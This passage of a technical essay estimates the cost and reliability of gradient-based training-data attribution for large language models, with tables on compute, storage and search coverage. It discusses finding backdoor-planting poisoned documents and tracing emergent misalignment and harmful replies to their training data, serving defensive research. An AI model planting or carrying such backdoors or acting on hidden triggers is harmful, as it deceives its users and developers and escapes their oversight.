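Data poisoning gives a realistic value for m. An attacker plants documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 documents had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, whose training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The table applies the formula to 250 documents in corpora of three sizes, the largest of which is the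 size of Llama 3's training corpus.

| Corpus (tokens) | Tokens searched | Fraction | Average number of the 250 in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.0% | 4.9 | 99% |
| 850 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.6% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 15 trillion | 5.1 billion | 0.034% | 0.09 | 8% |
| 15 trillion | 150 billion | 1% | 2.5 | 92% |

A sample of 5 billion tokens would almost certainly include a poisoned document from the smallest corpus but would probably miss all of them in the largest, which has 15 trillion tokens. If an attacker needs the same number of documents at any corpus size, the sample has to grow in proportion to the corpus to have the same chance of including one. The experiments stopped at 260 billion tokens, so assuming that 250 documents would be enough at 15 trillion is an extrapolation.

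The formula also assumes that the search picks documents independently. If all 250 documents were in one file and the search read a random selection of whole files, the chance of finding any of them would fall to f.

A sampled document must also rank high enough for someone to read it. If each sampled document ranks that high with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − fp)ᵐ. With f at 1% and p at 10%, that chance falls from 92% to 22%. Nobody knows p for pretraining data, but single-example rankings are imprecise even in small tests. Filtering the results can lower p further. Grosse and colleagues discarded sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. The same rule could discard a poisoned document whose effect comes from a short trigger phrase.

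Still, finding one relevant document may be enough, because a reader who recognises the trigger phrase in it can use exact-match search to find every other occurrence in the corpus within seconds.

### Smaller models as stand-ins

Each gradient takes less compute with a smaller model, so the same amount of compute covers more text. For example, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model instead of an 8-billion-parameter one reduces the compute per gradient by a factor of about 13.

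In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), researchers at the data company DatologyAI and the University of Illinois used Qwen 3 0.6B to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe replies. To save more compute, they ran the backward pass through only the model's last four blocks of layers and left out the curvature correction. The gradient computation took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

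The next table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an automated attack added an optimised string of characters to each request.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Attacks also succeeded less often on Llama 3.1 8B, so the small model's scores carried over to other model families and to a model 13 times its size. But removing a fifth of a dataset takes only a rough ranking. In a separate test on maths problems, the researchers found that using a smaller scoring model lowered quality too much.

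Scores transferred less reliably in their work on emergent misalignment. They took models that had become harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code and compared the gradients of the training examples with those of the models' harmful replies. They then measured the probability that an insecure example scores higher than a secure one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a Mistral model, this probability was 0.865 with its own harmful replies and 0.832 with those of a Qwen model. For the Qwen model, it was 0.604 with its own replies but 0.247 with Mistral's, which is worse than guessing. For the original Mistral model, before the harmful fine-tuning, it was 0.431 with its own replies. A stand-in that has not learned a behaviour may therefore be no use for finding its causes.

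In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested more directly whether data affects small and large models alike. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different data mixtures. The mixtures that raised or lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally did the same to the largest model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. This held even on some tasks where the small model did no better than guessing. The 40-million-parameter model was less reliable, especially on two question-answering datasets.

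These results concern whole mixtures, whereas attribution ranks single examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution only on image classifiers, using TRAK. On ImageNet, scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's outputs almost as well as the largest model's own scores (an LDS of 0.19 versus 0.21). Both values are low, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that the comparison could change with more accurate attribution methods.

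For single examples in language models, the evidence is less encouraging. Paulo and colleagues scored the same bad advice with eleven models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Rankings from two runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes correlated negatively for career and educational advice. Paulo and colleagues then retrained OLMo-3-7B on data filtered by other models' scores. Filtering with most of these scores had some effect, but less than filtering with OLMo-3-7B's own scores, and scores from the same family were not clearly better than scores from another.

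All the examples in that test were bad advice, so agreement between the models depended on small differences. A small model may still separate relevant from irrelevant text in a varied corpus, so using it to make a shortlist is easier to justify than trusting its final ranking. Even a shortlist could miss the abstract matches that Grosse and colleagues saw only in their largest models. Those models were also stand-ins for a larger assistant, which wrote many of the replies.

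Another option is to compress the target model itself. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, do this with a method called IProX. It replaces each weight matrix W with a product of two thinner matrices, Ŵ, chosen to minimise

‖S^(1/2) · (W − Ŵ) · A^(1/2)‖²

Here A and S are covariance matrices like those in K-FAC. They give more weight to errors where inputs are large or where the loss is sensitive. Ordinary compression weights all errors equally, and in a test on a small network it preserved the loss fairly well but quickly distorted the influence scores. After compressing the model, IProX trains it to match the original's gradients and outputs.

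A version of Qwen3-4B compressed to 1.5 billion parameters selected better fine-tuning data than the ready-made Qwen3-1.7B did. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, IProX more than halved the compute. These savings are far smaller than the factor of 13 above. Better fine-tuning results also do not show that the compressed model ranks individual examples correctly. Still, Chen and colleagues have made choosing a stand-in less of a guess, since its size is adjustable and its gradients come from the model under study.

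### Searching only the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is a tiny part of the total training data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it makes up 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or 0.035%. That is about the same fraction as a 5-billion-token sample of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but searching all the fine-tuning data covers every document from that stage of training. If an attacker had poisoned the fine-tuning data, the search would score every poisoned document. Adding the 34 billion tokens from the model's intermediate training stage would still keep the search below 1% of the total.

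Even at this stage, the search can miss some of the data the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, but the stored dataset may contain only the tasks. A developer who wants to trace this training also has to save the attempts.

Restricting the search to fine-tuning data makes sense when fine-tuning is the likely cause of a behaviour, such as a change in tone, a new tendency to refuse or the emergent misalignment described above. It also makes it practical to check the results by retraining. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtered dataset, which would be infeasible for pretraining.

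The results also show why finding influential examples may not be enough to remove a behaviour. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same rate of harmful answers as training on all of it. Removing the most influential fifth therefore leaves many other examples that can contribute to the same change. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate of harmful answers to almost 55%.

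Searching only the fine-tuning data cannot show where a model acquired the knowledge or attitudes that fine-tuning brings out. Paulo and colleagues discuss one possible explanation for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a harmful persona the model learned earlier in training. In that case, a search of the fine-tuning data would find the advice but not the text behind the persona. Grosse and colleagues' searches show which pretraining text helped make a reply possible, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gave that reply rather than another.

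## What it would cost to search trillions of tokens

Developers train recent open models on 10 to 36 trillion tokens. That is 65 to 225 times the size of C4, the corpus Chang and colleagues indexed in full, and thousands of times the one or two billion tokens in the largest tests of LoGra and LoRIF.

### Recent training runs

Training takes about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token, a rule that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses. A gradient pass for a method like LoGra takes about 4.

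The next table converts FLOPs into processor time using a planning figure from *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model with 519 billion parameters. The report assumes that each H200 would sustain 384 trillion FLOPs a second, about 39% of its peak. At that rate, 1,024 processors running for 75 days gave a budget of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The token counts come from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), except Qwen3's, which comes from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). For Llama 3 8B, *It's All Training* (2026) quotes a reported 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, which matches the rule's result for 15 trillion tokens.

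| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Training FLOPs | Training, H200-hours | One gradient pass, H200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | 32 billion (3.8 billion) | 10.5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 170,000 | 120,000 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion (all) | 10.5 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 390,000 | 260,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion (3.3 billion) | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 520,000 | 340,000 |
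| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 520,000 | 350,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 million | 1.4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 4.7 million |

The hours are calculated from the rule rather than reported, assuming that every model would run at the same speed on the same hardware.

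Models are still growing. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Training it would take 6.2 × 10²³ FLOPs per trillion tokens, which is most of the compute used for Llama 3 8B's entire training run.

Token counts are not quite comparable between models, because each tokenizer splits text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers tested.

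The table leaves out closed models because commercial services do not disclose their training data, as *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Outsiders can only guess at the totals. However, the cost of a search as a share of training compute hardly depends on model or corpus size, so it can be estimated for closed models too.

The dollar figures below use the 2024 cloud prices that Choe and colleagues quote: $4 per A100-hour and $0.03 per terabyte-hour, or about $263,000 per petabyte per year. Prices vary a good deal. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) cites an estimate that uses $2 per hour for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and puts DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million processor-hours at $5.6 million.

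### Extrapolating to 15 trillion tokens

Every figure for 15 trillion tokens in this section is extrapolated from the rate in a much smaller experiment, on the assumption that thousands of processors would each keep up that speed. There is little public evidence for this assumption. When Quirke and colleagues tested how gradient collection speeds up with more hardware, they used 10 million tokens and at most 16 A100s.

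At the speed that Choe and colleagues measured for LoGra on Llama 3 8B, indexing 15 trillion tokens would take about 890,000 A100-hours and cost $3.5 million. Training the model at the same FLOPs per second would take 1.33 million A100-hours and cost $5.3 million, so indexing would take two thirds as much compute as training.

Storage would cost more than compute. The index would take up 52 petabytes (PB), and storing it would cost $14 million a year. Five months of storage would cost more than training the model.

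Indexing needs a third fewer FLOPs than training, but it may save no processor time, because it may use the processor less efficiently. On the newer H200, Hu and colleagues measured LoGra at 7,400 tokens a second with an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about 560,000 H200-hours, slightly more than the 520,000 hours for training in the table above. Their own method, FactGraSS, would take about 480,000 H200-hours.

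The best evidence for a larger model is LoRIF on Apertus-70B. Li and colleagues needed 186 to 200 hours on two H200s for 3.8 million examples of at most 512 tokens each, or at most 1.95 billion tokens in total. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 2.9 to 3.1 million H200-hours. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 4.6 million H200-hours, so the ratio of attribution to training compute is again about two thirds.

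This is a lower bound because many of the examples were probably shorter than 512 tokens. If they averaged 256 tokens, indexing would take about 6 million hours, more than the training run took. The lower bound would cost about $12 million at $4 an hour, or about $6 million at $2 an hour.

LoRIF's index would take 3 to 11 PB, much less than LoGra's, even though the model is almost nine times larger. The next table compares storage for several methods. The figure for EOGP, which stores one bit per number, assumes 512-token sequences. The last column shows the time to read the whole index once from 100 drives at 3 GB a second each, the disk speed in Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small.

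| Index | Bytes per token | Size for 15 trillion tokens | Storage per year | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra, 8 billion parameters | 3,500 | 52 PB | $14 million | 49 hours |
| LoRIF, 70 billion parameters, f = 64 | 740 | 11 PB | $2.9 million | 10 hours |
| TrackStar, 8 billion parameters | 600 | 9 PB | $2.4 million | 8 hours |
| EOGP, 32 billion parameters | 230 | 3.4 PB | $0.9 million | 3 hours |
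| LoRIF, 70 billion parameters, f = 256 | 180 | 2.8 PB | $0.7 million | 3 hours |
| Infini-gram (exact text search only) | 7 | 0.1 PB | $28,000 | no full read needed |

Storage sizes vary by a factor of almost 20 among the gradient methods, but the gradient pass takes a similar share of training compute in all of them. Better compression can therefore reduce storage to a small part of the total cost, leaving the gradient pass as nearly all of it.

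### How much a given budget can search

Suppose that a developer sets aside a share b of the processor time that went into training. The fraction of the corpus that this can search is

fraction = (6 · E · s · b) / (k · B)

up to a maximum of 1. The symbols are:

- E, the average number of times that training used each token
- s, the speed of the gradient pass in FLOPs per second, relative to training
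- k, the FLOPs per parameter per token in the gradient pass, about 4 for LoGra
- B, the number of gradient passes, which is 1 for a stored index and otherwise one per batch of queries

Training compute and search compute both scale with the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so these cancel out when the search budget is set as a fraction b of the training run. If training takes one epoch and the search makes a single pass at the same speed, the budget covers a fraction 1.5b of the corpus. For example, 1% of the training run covers 1.5% of the corpus, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or a trillion.

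The next table applies the formula to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The two recomputation columns show the case with no stored index, where each batch of queries needs its own pass over the same sample. One batch can hold a few hundred queries if the software compresses their gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did.

| Share of training compute | Stored index: tokens searched | Index size with LoGra's layout | Recomputing for 10 batches | Recomputing for 100 batches |
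|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5 billion (0.15%) | 79 TB | 2.25 billion (0.015%) | 225 million (0.0015%) |
| 1% | 225 billion (1.5%) | 790 TB | 22.5 billion (0.15%) | 2.25 billion (0.015%) |
| 10% | 2.25 trillion (15%) | 7.9 PB | 225 billion (1.5%) | 22.5 billion (0.15%) |
| 100% | all 15 trillion, with a third of the budget left | 52 PB | 2.25 trillion (15%) | 225 billion (1.5%) |

A budget of 1% is enough for a larger search than any published one for a language model. A random sample of that size would include three or four of 250 poisoned documents on average. With a budget of 0.1%, the sample would usually include none.

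Storage has no place in this formula because it costs money but no compute. If b is instead a share of the money spent on training, the fraction is

fraction = (b · K) / (I + y · S)

where K is the cost of training, I the cost of one pass over the whole corpus, S the yearly cost of storing the full index and y the number of years. For LoGra on the 8-billion-parameter model, K is $5.3 million, I is $3.5 million and S is $14 million. With one year of storage, the fraction is only about 0.3b, so a budget of 10% covers 3% of the corpus instead of 15%.

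Storage costs relatively less for a large model, because the cost of a pass grows with the number of active parameters, while the index size depends mainly on the compression. For LoRIF on the 70-billion-parameter model, at f = 64 and $4 per H200-hour, the fraction is about 1.2b.

At the same prices, whether an index is worth keeping depends on how many batches of queries a developer runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, building LoGra's index and storing it for a year costs about as much as five passes without an index. A developer with fewer batches would spend less by recomputing, and would also avoid the accuracy lost to projection. With LoRIF on the larger model, using the index costs less than recomputing by the second batch. Developers could also delete the index after running their queries, since storing 52 PB costs $1.2 million a month.

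A smaller stand-in model would stretch any of these budgets, to the extent that its influence scores carry over to the original.

### Reading a petabyte-scale index

The server in Li and colleagues' experiments has a 7 TB drive for most of its storage, and a 52 PB index would fill about 7,500 of these. At 3 GB a second, one drive would take almost four days to read a petabyte and about 200 days to read 52 PB, but 7,500 drives reading at once would finish in about 40 minutes. The reading time therefore depends less on the size of the index than on how many drives can deliver their data to processors at the same time.

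Each batch of queries also requires processor time. At Choe and colleagues' fastest scoring speed, comparing 256 queries with 15 trillion tokens would take about 26,000 A100-hours. This would cost $105,000 for the batch, or around $400 per query. The batch would cost 3% as much as building the index. With 1,000 A100s, the search would take a little over a day.

LoRIF needs less hardware. Li and colleagues' timings on the 70-billion-parameter model extrapolate to 20 days for 1,000 queries at f = 256 and 75 days at f = 64 on a single copy of their setup. With a hundred copies, those times would fall to 5 and 18 hours. That is fast enough to investigate a few hundred suspicious outputs, but too slow to attribute every reply of a public chatbot.

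Approximate search could make single queries much faster by skipping most of the index. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, expect the number of steps to grow with the logarithm of the number of training examples. A corpus ten times larger would then take only slightly longer to search, but the search would miss an unknown number of examples.

### What changes the estimate

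An index needs to include each passage only once, however many times the model trained on it. Chang and colleagues trained their model for two epochs, so at 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, building their index took about a third as much compute as training. The ratio would be two thirds with one epoch and a sixth with four.

Published token counts can include such repeats. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* calculates its count of 10.5 trillion tokens by multiplying training steps, batch size and sequence length, which counts a passage every time it appears. The number of distinct tokens may therefore be lower, and a full index would then take less compute than the first table suggests.

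Mixture-of-experts models take less compute to search than their total size suggests, because a gradient pass, like training, uses only the active parameters. But the processors must still hold all the parameters in memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 TB at two bytes each, which fills 23 H200s, not counting gradients.

The index is a harder problem. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and sends each token to 16 of them. If the choices were random, the probability that no token in a 512-token sequence would reach a given expert would be (1 − 16/896)⁵¹², or about 0.0001. Nearly every sequence would therefore produce a gradient for nearly every expert.

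According to the *Kimi K3* model card, 92 of the 93 layers are of this type. If each expert has three weight matrices, as Llama's MLP layers do, LoGra's layout would store a billion numbers per sequence. At four bytes each, they would take up 4 GB, about 2,500 times as much as for Llama 3 8B. Storing them for 15 trillion tokens would take around 120,000 PB. Actual routing is less even than this estimate assumes, so the true figure would be lower, but still far too large.

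Software would have to add up the projected gradients of many experts before storing them, much as TrackStar does for groups of layers. This would bring the index back to an ordinary size, but how much accuracy would be lost is unknown. The main accuracy tests, on GPT-2, Llama and OLMo, all used dense models.

DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2 were trained with versions of Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole. Muon does not keep AdamW's running average of squared gradients for each parameter. TrackStar's optimizer correction and AdamW-influence both use that average, so they would need changes to work with Muon, and this mismatch affects accuracy more than cost.

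LoGra stores the same amount of data for a sequence of any length, so splitting the training data into longer sequences makes the index smaller. With LLM-jp-4's training length of 4,096 tokens, LoGra's 52 PB would shrink to about 6 PB. But each stored gradient would mix the effects of eight times as much text, often from several unrelated documents, and a user would have to recompute gradients for shorter pieces to find the relevant passage.

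Cutting a long document into short pieces, by contrast, changes the gradient of a piece from the middle, because the model processes it without the earlier text. The scores would therefore miss whatever the model learned about connecting distant passages. DeepSeek-V4 accepts a million tokens at once, which makes almost 2,000 pieces of 512 tokens.

**Reinforcement learning.** In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another to evaluate them with a reference model, and a full training step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOPs per parameter per generated token. A gradient pass at 4 FLOPs would therefore take about 40% of this stage's compute, if the developer had saved the answers.

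The lack of theory is a bigger obstacle than the compute. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* noted in 2024 that no theoretically grounded attribution method existed for reinforcement learning, even for a model with no pretraining. It also describes attribution across training stages with different loss functions as an open question. The influence formula can score a saved answer, but it does not trace which data led an earlier version of the model to write that answer.

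*DeepSeek-V4* describes another step, training separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The final model then generates text and learns to match the specialists' predictions on it. A behaviour in the final model may therefore come from data used to train only a specialist. Tracing that behaviour to its source would also require gradients from the specialist, and so a second set of checkpoints and indexes.

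**New versions.** Each index works for only one model, so the two LLM-jp-4 models would need separate indexes even though they were trained on the same mixture of text. A developer who pretrains three models a year would pay for three passes over the pretraining data, and for three times the storage if all three models are to stay searchable. Versions that differ only in fine-tuning can share one pass over the pretraining data if the developer uses the two-stage formula from Bao and colleagues.

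Recording gradients during training reduces this cost. Quirke and colleagues estimate that it slows training by 17%. For Llama 3 8B, that would add about 230,000 A100-hours and cost $0.9 million, compared with $3.5 million for a separate pass. *Traceprop* similarly builds the curvature from quantities that training already computes. Neither method saves storage, and the recorded gradients are not those of the final model.

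### Published judgements of feasibility

In mid-2024, Cheng and colleagues judged that attribution was no longer infeasible for frontier models. They estimated that preparation would take about as much compute as pretraining and around 1 PB of storage. Rates measured since then support their compute estimate, though it may be slightly high.

Their storage estimate looks too low. It assumes 60 billion sequences with 16,384 numbers each, which comes to 1 PB only at one byte per number. TrackStar keeps four times as many numbers per sequence, and Chang and colleagues found that accuracy on an 8-billion-parameter model was still rising with the number kept at that size. LoGra's index for Llama 3 8B probably keeps at least 24 times as many as the estimate assumes. A 1 PB index is possible, but no evidence yet shows that it would be accurate enough to be useful.

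Cheng and colleagues expected efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models within two to five years, which would be between mid-2026 and mid-2029. They also warned that nobody had tested the compressed methods at that scale and that there was no good way to measure their accuracy there. LoRIF has since extended stored indexes to a 70-billion-parameter model, but only for fine-tuning data. Accuracy at that size has been measured only with tail-patch scores and a language model's relevance ratings, not by comparing the rankings with retrained models.

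Li and colleagues write that LoRIF "makes gradient-based TDA [training-data attribution] practical at frontier scale". This is fair for the size of the model and for fine-tuning datasets of a few million examples, but not yet for a frontier pretraining corpus. Their experiment covered at most 1.95 billion tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion is about 7,700 times as large. They acknowledge that the gradient pass can still require substantial compute and that tests at full pretraining scale remain future work.

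The most complete search published by an AI company is from Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who covered every passage in the training corpus of a research model they had trained on 160 billion tokens. Scaling up to DeepSeek-V4-Pro would mean about 200 times as many tokens and six times as many active parameters, so about 1,200 times the compute. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and Ruis and colleagues at Cohere searched samples of a few billion tokens. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens, but only by matching text.

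Companies may have done more attribution work than they have published. Cheng and colleagues think developers have good reasons to use attribution privately, because it could help them improve their models, and to keep it from the public, because it could expose their data and create legal liability. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run could afford a sample of 1% or even 10%.

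Whether a larger search is worth the money depends on its purpose. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution used to choose better training data should have to beat simpler selection methods at the same total cost, including indexing. By this standard, a full index has to improve the next model more than the same compute would if spent on further training or on testing different data mixtures. Because a ranking of documents applies only to the run that produced it, they propose using attribution to discover general properties of useful or harmful text, which a filter that needs little compute could then detect in any corpus.

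Coalson and colleagues needed little compute to trace a model's toxic outputs to its training data. They applied EK-FAC to a model with 160 million parameters and one billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting text. Penalising 2% of the tokens during pretraining worked much better than removing documents, making toxic output 4 to 10 times less common. The tokens selected with the small model also worked for models of up to a billion parameters.

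Computing gradients for one billion tokens with such a small model takes less than a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3 8B. But the larger models were trained on the same text, so the experiment does not show that the findings would apply to a new corpus. Matlin and colleagues add that a simple toxicity classifier might perform equally well once the comparison includes the computing resources EK-FAC uses.
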